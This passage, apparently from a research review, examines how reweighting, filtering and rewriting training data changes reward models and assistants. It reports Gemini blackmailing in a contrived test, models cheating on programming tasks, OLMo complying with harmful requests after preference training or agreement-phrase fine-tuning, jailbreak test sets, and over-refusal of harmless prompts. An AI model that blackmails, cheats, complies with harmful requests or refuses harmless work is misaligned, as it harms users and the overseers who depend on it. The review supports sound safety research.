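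Nearly all the weights changed. They formed a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3 percent were negative, so Wang and colleagues swapped the labels of about 4,000 pairs. The headline result therefore shows the effect of reweighting a whole dataset, and is only weak evidence about reweighting a few percent of it. Minimising the sum of squared changes makes this outcome likely, because many small changes add less to that sum than a few large ones. Minimising the sum of absolute changes would instead concentrate them on a handful of pairs with enormous weights, so a developer who wanted to alter a few percent of the data would also need to cap each weight.

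The changes were also too large for the linear theory to hold. At strength 250, the predicted shifts are about equal to the target, and so about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory gives only a direction. They chose the target and strength by trying several combinations. Another combination they tried, a target of +4, −1 and −2 at strength 100, had a smaller trade-off, raising accuracy on Hard by 9.2 points while hardly changing RewardBench 2.

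Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both as the target for the reweighting and as a test of the retrained reward model. The model never trained on RM-Bench's prompts, but the weights depend on them, so some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but the team consulted it when choosing the target and strength, so it is not a fully independent test either.

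Some evidence suggests that susceptibilities contribute more than a simple preference for short answers. Wang and colleagues trained another model with weights based only on the difference in word count between the two responses. Accuracy fell to 46 percent on Easy and rose to 72 percent on Hard, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They ran this comparison once and did not tune it, so a weaker length rule might have done better.

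They did not run a random control, such as shuffling the same weights among the pairs. Shuffled weights would probably not raise accuracy on Hard while lowering it on Easy, but this control could show how much of the loss on RewardBench 2 comes from swapping thousands of labels, regardless of which pairs are swapped.

Developers can get a similar gain without retraining. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) find the internal features of a reward model that respond to formatting and switch them off whenever the model scores a response. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on Hard by an average of 7.3 points. In the best result from their main test, accuracy rose 10.3 points on Hard and fell 5.5 on Easy. The fifteen-part target achieved almost the same result on a different base model.

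Better data can achieve far more than either method. Wang and colleagues cite a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million curated pairs, that scores 86.5 percent on Hard and 95.0 percent on Normal. Its developers therefore did not have to accept more errors of one kind to reduce the other.

### Tracing a loss of accuracy to 2,112 pairs

The three-part target had a serious side effect that doesn't show up in the averages. RM-Bench includes 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question, and the incorrect one refuses. With the three-part target, accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent in the Easy version and by 16.8 points in the Normal version.

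An assistant trained with such a reward model might learn to refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues measured how the reward model scored responses but did not train an assistant with it, so its effect on an assistant's behaviour is unknown.

They suspected that length was the cause. A full answer to a harmless question is usually much longer than a refusal, so weights that penalise length would also penalise helpful answers. To check, they searched the training data for common refusal phrases and found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

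The weights were lowest for pairs in which the chosen answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. These 2,112 pairs, 2.8 percent of the data, had an average weight of 0.27. More than a quarter of their weights were negative, so after the label swap nearly 600 pairs trained the model to prefer the refusal. Almost all the pairs in this group came from a dataset built for the safety classifier WildGuard and used prompts that looked suspicious but were harmless.

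Length explains only part of the low weights. Among pairs in which neither response was a refusal, those whose chosen answer was more than twice as long as the rejected one had an average weight of 0.56. By this comparison, length accounts for about 60 percent of the reduction, and the rest is related to refusals.

Wang and colleagues then reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1, left all the other weights as they were, and retrained with five seeds. The drop in accuracy on Easy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the drop on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The weights of 2.8 percent of the data had therefore caused about two thirds of the drop. Resetting them did not worsen the other results. Accuracy on Hard still rose by 14.6 points overall, and RewardBench 2 still fell by 1.4.

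This is the study's best evidence that a small part of the data can control a tendency related to refusal. Three further experiments would strengthen it. Resetting 2,112 random pairs would show how much the choice of pairs mattered. Changing only the chosen 2,112 pairs, with every other weight at 1, would show whether they can cause the damage by themselves. Giving the negatively weighted pairs a weight of 0 instead of swapping their labels would also help, because the swap may have caused much of the damage.

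The researchers could trace the problem because each weight belongs to a pair that a person can read. But they started with a guess about refusals and length, and they knew where to look because the benchmark had a separate category for harmless requests, whereas average accuracy alone would have hidden the problem.

### A more detailed target

The three-part target averaged each loss over all kinds of prompt, so a large loss in one category could help raise the average loss on Easy. Wang and colleagues therefore split each of the three losses into five categories, giving 15 quantities. In every category they aimed to raise the loss on Easy, hold it steady on Normal and lower it on Hard. The table compares accuracy, in percent, under the two targets.

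| Category | Easy: unweighted | Easy: three-part | Easy: fifteen-part | Hard: unweighted | Hard: three-part | Hard: fifteen-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 88.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 | 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 21.4 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| Harmless requests | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 84.7 |

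The loss on harmless requests almost disappeared, without any special treatment of the 2,112 pairs. The overall gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, but average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points. Neither target had much effect on code.

The drop in the RewardBench 2 score grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. One possible reason is that weights computed from 15 parts of one benchmark fit that benchmark too closely. Another is that the intervention was rougher, because the weights varied more and the share of negative weights rose from 5.3 to 18.1 percent, or about 13,500 pairs with swapped labels. Resetting the 2,112 pairs under the simpler target left more of the damage on harmless requests but lowered the RewardBench 2 score much less.

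The weights depend on the target as well as on the quality of the data. One source, which supplied 22,624 of the pairs, received low weights under the fifteen-part target, although its pairs looked reasonable and generally improved the reward model. They helped more on Easy than on Hard, which conflicted with the target. Pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter style bias, received above-average weights, as one would hope. A developer who permanently discarded data with low weights could lose useful examples.

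### Using the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also used the preference weights computed with Gemma 2 9B to train reward models from two other sizes of Gemma 2 and from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without computing new susceptibilities. The table shows the average change over five seeds, in percentage points.

| Model | Hard: three-part | RewardBench 2: three-part | Hard: fifteen-part | RewardBench 2: fifteen-part |
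|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the one they came from. On Llama, the gains were less than twice their standard errors, so they may be due to chance. The fifteen-part weights lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points, slightly more than they lowered Gemma 2 9B's. Since the drop carried over to Llama but most of the benefit did not, much of the drop seems to come from general damage caused by the altered data rather than from removing the bias.

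Reusing weights matters because they take a lot of computing to produce. The sampler produced 400 models, and scoring every training pair with each of them took about 30 million loss calculations. The whole estimate took about 2,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, or roughly $8,000 at an illustrative price of $4 an hour. A new target for the same quantities requires only a small matrix calculation and another training run, with no further sampling. For the 3-million-parameter language model, measuring enough susceptibilities had taken about 500 times as much computing as training.

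A developer could therefore compute weights on a small model and use them to train a larger one from the same family. The success with Gemma 2 27B supports this, although that model is only three times the size of the one used to compute the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest using the same method to reduce sycophancy, by contrasting more and less sycophantic data. They expect this to be harder, because RM-Bench can vary style while keeping the content fixed, whereas sycophancy is harder to separate from real quality.

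## Testing the result against random removal

Scores are useful for steering only if changing the high-scoring examples affects the behaviour more than changing random ones. Rosser and Lee made this comparison on ordinary assistant data in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (July 2026). For most of the behaviours they studied, deleting the highest-scoring examples worked no better than deleting the same number at random.

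### How the filtering experiment worked

Retraining on all of Olmo 3 Think 7B's 2.27 million SFT examples would have been too slow, so Rosser and Lee used a sample of about 25,000, roughly 1 percent, with the same mix of categories. They started from the midtrained Olmo 3 7B and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while keeping the original parameters fixed.

They looked for behaviours that the official fine-tuned model showed more than the midtrained one, and settled on seven:

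- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and suggesting something else

They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

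Rosser and Lee then scored every training example for each behaviour with four families of methods. The probe was a simple classifier trained on the activations of responses written by Olmo 3 32B, to distinguish those that strongly showed the behaviour from those that strongly lacked it. The activation method compared how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on a training example with how it shifted them on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The third method used influence functions with EK-FAC. For the fourth, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each example from −5 to 5.

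For each method, the researchers removed the top 10 percent of examples (about 2,500) or the top 25 percent (about 6,250) and retrained from the midtrained model. For the control models, they removed the same number of examples at random.

### A control with known bad examples

To test whether the methods could find a known cause, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign chats. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model on the rest. GPT-4o then judged 100 of the retrained model's answers to each of eight questions.

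| Method of removal | Misaligned answers (%) | Bad examples removed | Benign examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 13.94 | 3,019 | 2,981 |
| EK-FAC | 12.15 | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Activation | 6.14 | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Probe | 2.65 | 4,583 | 1,417 |
| Judge model | 0.00 | 5,837 | 163 |
| Known source labels | 0.00 | 6,000 | 0 |

Random removal cut the misalignment rate by almost 5 points, even though half of the remaining examples were still bad. EK-FAC cut it by 6.6 points, only 1.8 more than random removal. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs, so EK-FAC may have added nothing. EK-FAC also removed more bad examples than the activation method but left a misalignment rate about twice as high, so the number of bad examples removed does not fully predict the result.

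The judge and the probe clearly passed the test, but the test was easy. Half the data was bad, as in the mixtures that Kowal and colleagues used, and each method could remove half the data instead of a few percent. The bad half differed from the rest in topic as well as quality.

### Habits that survived filtering

On the real SFT data, removing the top 10 percent beat random removal only for refusal and in one other case, which was misleading. Removing 25 percent also left most of the behaviour in place.

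The clearest failure was in reducing how often the model told users that their feelings are valid. About 0.2 percent of the examples, or around 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee removed fifty times as many examples, and the model still used the phrase as often as before.

They also removed progressively more data for one combination, both-sides framing scored by the judge model. The habit became less common as the dataset shrank, but it declined just as much when they removed random examples.

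The apparent success of the probe for ethical frameworks was misleading. The retrained model cited ethical frameworks less often, but it also scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviours. The fine-tuning had largely failed to turn it into an assistant, so the drop was weak evidence about which examples had taught it to cite ethical frameworks.

In another experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. The resulting models still leaned liberal and presented both sides of questions. They also used bold text and validated feelings, though less strongly, and they did not refuse more often. If training on programming exercises is enough to produce a habit, deleting the conversations that most obviously display it will probably not remove it.

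Two features of the study limit what the negative results can show. With 100 questions per behaviour, the difference between two models can have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the tests could easily miss a modest advantage over random removal. The fine-tuned model was also a poor assistant, giving a usable answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the official model and 14.5 percent for the midtrained one. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often gave usable answers less often too, so part of any decline may reflect weaker training in general.

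### Why refusal was different

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples ranked highest by the probe or the judge reduced it more than random removal did. Rosser and Lee also tested the reverse by adding the top-scoring 25 percent of examples to the coding-only data. Refusal returned, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10 percent. Adding a random 25 percent would be the matching control, since ordinary chats might also restore some refusals.

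The small amount of safety data may help explain this exception. Safety sources make up just under 4 percent of the full SFT dataset, which would be about 1,000 examples in a sample of 25,000. Removing 2,500 examples could therefore eliminate nearly all of them. The refusal test would then resemble the financial-advice control, where the relevant data was also distinct and the methods could remove almost all of it.

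*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another successful case. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Removing the preference data that a probe had flagged and then retraining the model significantly reduced this behaviour.

### Three explanations for the failures

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that the midtrained model already had many of these habits. On this view, SFT makes the model act consistently as an assistant, and the habits come with that role. Midtraining had already included mathematics, code, reasoning traces and the Tulu 3 assistant data, which the developers later reused for SFT.

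The midtrained model behaved more like the fine-tuned model when its reasoning was made to start with "Okay," and, separately, when only its usable answers were counted. For some behaviours the gap disappeared, but a clear gap remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal. In another test, both models continued responses from the official model that had been cut off just before a behaviour appeared. Most of the behaviours were common to both models, but SFT seemed to have taught validation of feelings and refusal.

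The explanation therefore fits political lean and both-sides framing better than it fits validation of feelings, which SFT seems to have taught but filtering did not remove. To reduce the role of midtraining, Rosser and Lee also started from the version of Olmo 3 that had only been pretrained. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validation of feelings at 10 percent, and training on narrow data reproduced the habits less fully. Both results suggest that midtraining had supplied part of the behaviour, but filtering was still less effective than they had expected.

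Alternatively, SFT may in fact teach the habits, but through weak signals in many examples. The parallel decline under targeted and random removal fits this explanation, as does the success of coding-only training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) provides related evidence from traits that researchers deliberately planted in preference data. Removing the tokens that carried a trait worked less reliably when the trait was broad and diffuse.

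A simple calculation shows why a good scoring method could be hard to distinguish from random removal. Suppose the rate of a habit is s/(s + 0.1), where s is the share of the original signal left in the data. The rate is 91 percent with all the data and 90 percent after removing a random tenth. If a scoring method instead found a tenth that carried 30 percent of the signal, removing it would lower the rate to 87.5 percent. Those examples would be three times as important as average, but a test with 100 questions would probably miss the difference between 90 and 87.5 percent.

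The scores may also be poor. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in the control, so its failure on the real data is weak evidence about how the habits arose. The judge did very well in the control, but its instructions may have been badly suited to behaviours such as using bold text or the phrase "your feelings are valid". For every behaviour, the judge had to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals such as compliance, deference and hedging. Poor scores cannot explain the results of coding-only training, however, because that experiment did not use them.

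In one more experiment, Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text in the training data instead of using the scores. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. But a reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing bold from the right data did reduce that share. The reader believed that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding examples, although Rosser and Lee's description refers to the training data in general.

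The same reader could not reproduce the original gap between the models. Rosser and Lee found bold text in 29 percent of the midtrained model's answers and 96 percent after fine-tuning. Using a chat template, the reader found it in 69 percent of the midtrained model's answers. The reader warned that the test questions may have differed and that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. If the higher figure is right, the midtrained model already used bold text often, and fine-tuning increased it less than the original comparison suggests.

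Other readers questioned how new or general the finding was. One called the title misleading and said practitioners already knew the result informally. Rosser and Lee agreed that their work does not apply to filtering pretraining data. Tice and colleagues had reduced misaligned choices by removing discussion of AI from that kind of data.

Another reader compared the result with "phantom transfer", in which a model picks up a preference, such as one for Catholicism, even after the removal of every training example that seems likely to cause it. The reader suggested that features scattered through the text push the model towards a persona with that preference, in ways people cannot interpret. One of the study's authors suspected instead that the remaining examples slightly favour Catholicism and that an expert could notice this. Which explanation is right matters to developers, because a better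 judge could find subtle meanings but not features that no reader can recognise.

### Where Gemini's safety habits come from

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had encountered the same problem with its own models. In June 2026 it published two posts about the effect of SFT on Gemini.

For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only, and fine-tuned them on the Gemini SFT data. It compared the results with the production models, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered:

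- moral dilemmas about AI behaviour
- awareness of being in an evaluation
- unsafe answers and over-refusal
- cheating on a programming task
- responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio

The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related properties, which makes SFT a good stage to intervene. It did not expect the result to hold for every model family, or necessarily for future versions of Gemini.

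One reader asked how the models behaved before SFT, since the comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning might be bad at teaching safety, in which case a developer with a stronger method could see a larger change at that stage. A further doubt was that the tests might have missed the properties that reinforcement learning affects most.

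If SFT matters this much, filtering its data should be a natural way to change a model. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, the team reports that it often works surprisingly badly. The post examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT:

- negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong
- date confusion, or doubt that the year is really 2026, when it summarises recent documents
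- blackmail in a contrived test scenario

### Replacing responses instead of dropping prompts

To find the source of these traits, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3. It kept the prompts the same but varied which model wrote the responses. One set contained the original Olmo responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

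Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on the original Olmo responses. The pattern was the same with the two other teachers, and students broadly resembled their teachers on these traits. Negative emotion declined when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the responses.

The team had begun with seven hypotheses. The table gives the evidence on each.

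| Why a trait might survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Still possible |
| Unrelated text carries the trait between models with the same initial parameters | Against, because the teacher and student started from different parameters |
| SFT evokes a Gemini persona learned in pretraining | Against a simple version, because the three traits behaved differently |
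| The SFT data as a whole implies an assistant with the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the right behaviour unspecified | Against for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| The choice of prompts itself causes the trait | Against for date confusion and blackmail |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Against for date confusion and blackmail |

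The team then mixed responses from Gemini and Olmo. When it chose prompts at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini responses. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to require fewer Gemini responses.

Choosing prompts by content had a much larger effect. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini responses for these prompts and Olmo responses for the rest was enough to cause date confusion, and the reverse mixture prevented it. The 540 prompts that led to role-play had a similar effect on blackmail.

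Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. A model trained on Gemini responses to all the other prompts still showed date confusion, even though the examples most closely tied to the trait were gone. The team describes this as related behaviour filling the gap, but could not tell whether that behaviour came from milder examples or from a general persona.

A model trained on the Olmo responses learns from hundreds of answers that handle dates normally, while a model trained without those prompts has to generalise from the rest of the data. This helps explain why giving examples a weight of zero can fail even when the scores identify the right ones.

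The evidence for a small decisive subset is stronger for date confusion than for blackmail. None of the other subsets affected date confusion more than the random mixtures would predict, but almost every subset affected blackmail. Gemini responses to 89 prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, increased blackmail. Those prompts came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and at least one of the two models had refused each of them. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that many kinds of Gemini response can pass on this tendency. Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it rarely recognises the opportunity.

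In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list both posts as part of a Google DeepMind programme that works with the Gemini teams to put alignment methods into production.

### A procedure for judging a claimed effect

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that filtering can beat random removal, and their experiment is a good model for testing this. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 7B model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Removing a random 20 percent of the examples left the rate at about 45 percent. Removing the 20 percent with the highest influence lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the 20 percent with the lowest influence raised it to nearly 55 percent. Because all the examples were bad, the method had to distinguish them by how much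 harm each did, not just separate bad examples from good ones.

The following steps draw on that study and on the problems in the others.

1. Compare the result with a random control that uses examples of similar length and source and the same number of training steps. When Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant, their results barely changed. They also compared influence functions with WildGuard, the safety classifier. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, so the influence scores had captured more than obvious harmfulness.

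2. Repeat the training with several seeds. Yu and colleagues warn that randomness in training makes retraining an unreliable standard for judging attribution scores. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, using four initialisations and three data orders. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 5.7 points. With 12 runs on each side, it falls to 1.6, small enough to detect a 5-point effect. A developer should also count the comparisons. Seven behaviours, four methods and two removal levels make 56, and about three of these would pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level even if no method worked.

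3. Check for a dose-response. Larger interventions should generally have larger effects, and examples with higher scores should matter more. Paulo and colleagues divided their data into ten groups by influence and trained on each separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and the least influential lowered it by about 20. The trend was clear across the range, though not perfectly regular. Luo and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind when they varied the weight on influential examples.

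4. Test on prompts that played no part in the scoring. Paulo and colleagues sorted their 44 test questions into three groups: everyday advice, safety, and the model's persona and views. Scores based on one group also predicted the effect of training on the other two. Scores based on only half the questions worked about as well as scores based on all of them.

5. Measure what else has changed. A test of general ability as an assistant can reveal a failed training run, such as the one behind the apparent success with ethical frameworks. A change in refusal also calls for a test of over-refusal, which Luo and colleagues found had increased when they rewrote responses to make a model safer.

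## Refusal and abstention: removing, relabelling or rewriting a few percent

Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce only one habit, refusal, by deleting high-scoring SFT examples. Deletion had different effects in two other studies, both of OLMo 2 7B. When Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5 percent of the model's SFT examples or doubled their weight, its refusals hardly changed. When Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire deleted about 8 percent of its preference pairs, a harmful behaviour fell by nearly two thirds. In both studies, changing what the examples taught had a larger effect than deleting or reweighting them.

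### Rewriting responses to teach abstention

Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether reweighting influential examples so often fails because influence functions identify the wrong examples or because reweighting is a poor way to use the right ones. They began with abstention in four models: OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B. They collected 300 questions that nobody can reliably answer, most of them with no known answer or a false premise, and paired each with a short reply declining to answer. The behaviour score was the average log-probability of those replies. For each model, they then used influence functions to rank the 64,000 training examples by their estimated effect on this score.

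They took 1,600 examples from the top of the ranking and 1,600 from the bottom, and changed one set at a time. They doubled its weight, deleted it, replaced its responses with abstentions from a pool of 80, or replaced them with phrases of agreement from a pool of 20, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." They made the same changes to random sets.

According to the scores, doubling the weight of the top set or deleting the bottom set should make a model abstain more, and the opposite changes should make it abstain less. These predictions were unreliable. The effects varied between models and during training, were often no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights showed no regular trend, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600.

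Rewriting moved abstention in the intended direction. Each cell in the table gives abstention recall, then precision.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten as abstentions | Top set rewritten | Bottom set rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.354 / 0.663 | 0.385 / 0.663 | 0.430 / 0.631 | 0.490 / 0.617 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 / 0.746 | 0.476 / 0.672 | 0.561 / 0.694 | 0.632 / 0.638 |
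| Gemma 3 4B | 0.420 / 0.725 | 0.475 / 0.723 | 0.628 / 0.660 | 0.493 / 0.717 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.469 / 0.770 | 0.502 / 0.727 | 0.597 / 0.707 | 0.633 / 0.677 |

Rewriting random examples produced at most about a quarter of the best gain in recall, and almost no gain in Qwen3.5-2B, so the choice of examples mattered a good deal. The phrases of agreement lowered recall, and also had a larger effect in the selected sets than in random ones. Both kinds of rewriting generally worked better with 3,200 examples than with 800.

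Recall rose but precision fell, because the models abstained on more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones. Accuracy over all the questions stayed within 1.5 points of the unchanged model. Luo and colleagues emphasise that F1, which combines precision and recall, improved in every model. However, the flat accuracy suggests that the models mostly became more likely to abstain, not much better at identifying which questions have answers.

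Abstention recall rose most on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two types that made up most of the 300 target questions. It rose much less on subjective questions and on questions that left out necessary context. Rewriting random examples produced smaller gains that were more even across question types.

### Why rewriting did more than doubling

Rewriting an example's response can change the abstention score more than reweighting the example. Suppose training on the original response raises the score by 1 unit and training on an abstention would raise it by 5. Doubling the example's weight adds 1, deleting the example subtracts 1, and rewriting its response as an abstention adds 4. If the original response instead lowers the score by 1, deleting the example adds 1 and rewriting it adds 6.

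Luo and colleagues made this comparison with real gradients by recalculating each example's influence with an abstention as its response, while holding the trained model, the curvature estimate and the target questions fixed. The scores rose at both ends of the ranking, but they rose most at the bottom, where they changed from negative to positive. This is consistent with the results from the three models in which rewriting the bottom set worked best. A separate estimate from sampled nearby models also favoured the rewritten responses throughout training.

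The ranking seems to have been better at finding influential examples than at predicting the direction of their effect. In OLMo 2 1B, choosing examples by the size of their influence alone worked nearly as well as also using its sign. Both methods beat every alternative tested, including gradient similarity, training loss and a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe did badly when the aim was to strengthen abstention, probably because many of the examples it selected already contained abstentions and left little to rewrite.

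A developer might be able to compute the ranking on a small model and use it on a larger one. The top sets of OLMo 2 1B and 7B shared 41.5 percent of their examples, and the bottom sets shared 49.5 percent, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. Rewriting the examples that OLMo 2 1B ranked highest or lowest generally worked better than rewriting random ones in the other three models. But the sign of an example's score may not carry over from one model to another, since 12.5 to 15.2 percent of Gemma 3 4B's bottom set appeared in the top sets of the other models.

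Rewriting had little effect on OLMo 2 1B's general ability. The model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 38.7 to about 36 percent, but random rewriting lowered it by as much.

### Rewriting responses to teach refusal

For safety, Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with 300 harmful requests as the target and 100 stock refusals that refer to safety rules. They measured early in fine-tuning, while safety scores were still rising, because the Tulu 3 training data already contains safety examples. The table's average covers five tests with harmful prompts, including WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Higher is better in every column.

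| Change to 1,600 examples | Set | Average of five harmful-prompt tests | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.805 | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Weight doubled | Top | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| | Bottom | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.544 |
| | Random | 0.799 | 0.793 | 0.524 |
| Deleted | Top | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.472 |
| | Bottom | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| | Random | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.600 |
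| Rewritten as refusals | Top | 0.849 | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| | Bottom | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| | Random | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten as agreement | Top | 0.455 | 0.334 | 0.252 |
| | Bottom | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.420 |
| | Random | 0.549 | 0.346 | 0.444 |

All six reweighted models had a lower average than the model trained on unchanged data. Doubling the weight of the top set should have strengthened refusal, but it gave a slightly lower average than doubling the weight of the bottom set. Deleting random examples lowered the average more than deleting either selected set.

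Rewriting the top set's responses as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by 8.8 points, while doing the same to random examples raised it by 0.3, so almost all of the gain came from selection. Selection mattered less when the new responses were phrases of agreement. Rewriting either random examples or the bottom set cut the five-test average by 26 points, and rewriting the top set cut it by 9 more.

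It therefore seems easier to weaken refusal with arbitrary examples than to strengthen it. This may be because a model that learns to begin every answer with agreement also does so when the request is harmful. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Safety at One Shot*. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to present itself as an obedient agent that always agrees before it answers, it complied with 84.5 percent of harmful requests, up from 1.5 percent. The stock phrases in Luo and colleagues' experiment contain no harmful information, though, so the scores overstate the harm if the judge counts a bare promise to help as compliance.

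Rewriting the top set as refusals also halved the XSTest score, from 0.516 to 0.252, which suggests that the model refused many more harmless requests. Every XSTest score in the study is a multiple of 1/250, so the test probably used 250 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points, far smaller than the 26-point drop. Rewriting randomly chosen examples left the score at 0.504, so the selection that made the model safer also made it less helpful. Luo and colleagues attribute this to their broad target, which combined many kinds of harmful request.

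Two other results make the amount of over-refusal uncertain. Rewriting the top set as agreement also lowered the XSTest score, to 0.252, and over-refusal is an unlikely cause of that drop. The model may have produced stock phrases that the judge did not accept as answers. The score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.644 to 0.764 when the model learned to refuse and fell to 0.288 when it learned to agree. It should have moved the other way if it counts helpful answers, as "higher is better" implies. If it counts refusals instead, these changes support the finding of over-refusal.

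### Preference pairs that rewarded compliance

OLMo 2 7B stopped refusing some harmful requests during preference training (DPO). After SFT, it declined to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still declined the plain request, but complied in 95 percent of attempts when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Goodfire's researchers noticed this pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They picked 120 harmful requests with a formatting instruction and sampled 100 responses to each. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply from SFT to DPO, and even more in OLMo 2 32B.

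One possible cause is how the developers built the preference data. For each prompt, they collected responses from several models in a pool of 20 and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. They used the highest-graded response as the accepted one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest. A skilful harmful answer could therefore score higher than a refusal, and DPO would teach the model to prefer it.

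To find such pairs, the researchers built a probe in three steps.

1. They had Grok 4, a model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests, added formatting instructions, and sampled responses from the model before and after DPO. They kept the 150 prompts for which only the combination of DPO and a formatting instruction led to harmful answers.

2. For each of these prompts, they ran both models' responses through the SFT model, averaged its activations over each response, and subtracted the average for the SFT response from the average for the DPO response. The mean of the 150 differences was the probe direction, p.

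3. For each training pair i, they computed a similar difference, dᵢ, between the accepted and rejected responses. They ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, p · dᵢ / (|p| |dᵢ|).

A high cosine means the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the new harmful answers differ from the old refusals. As a check, the researchers added p to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with many more of the harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but with hardly any more of those without one.

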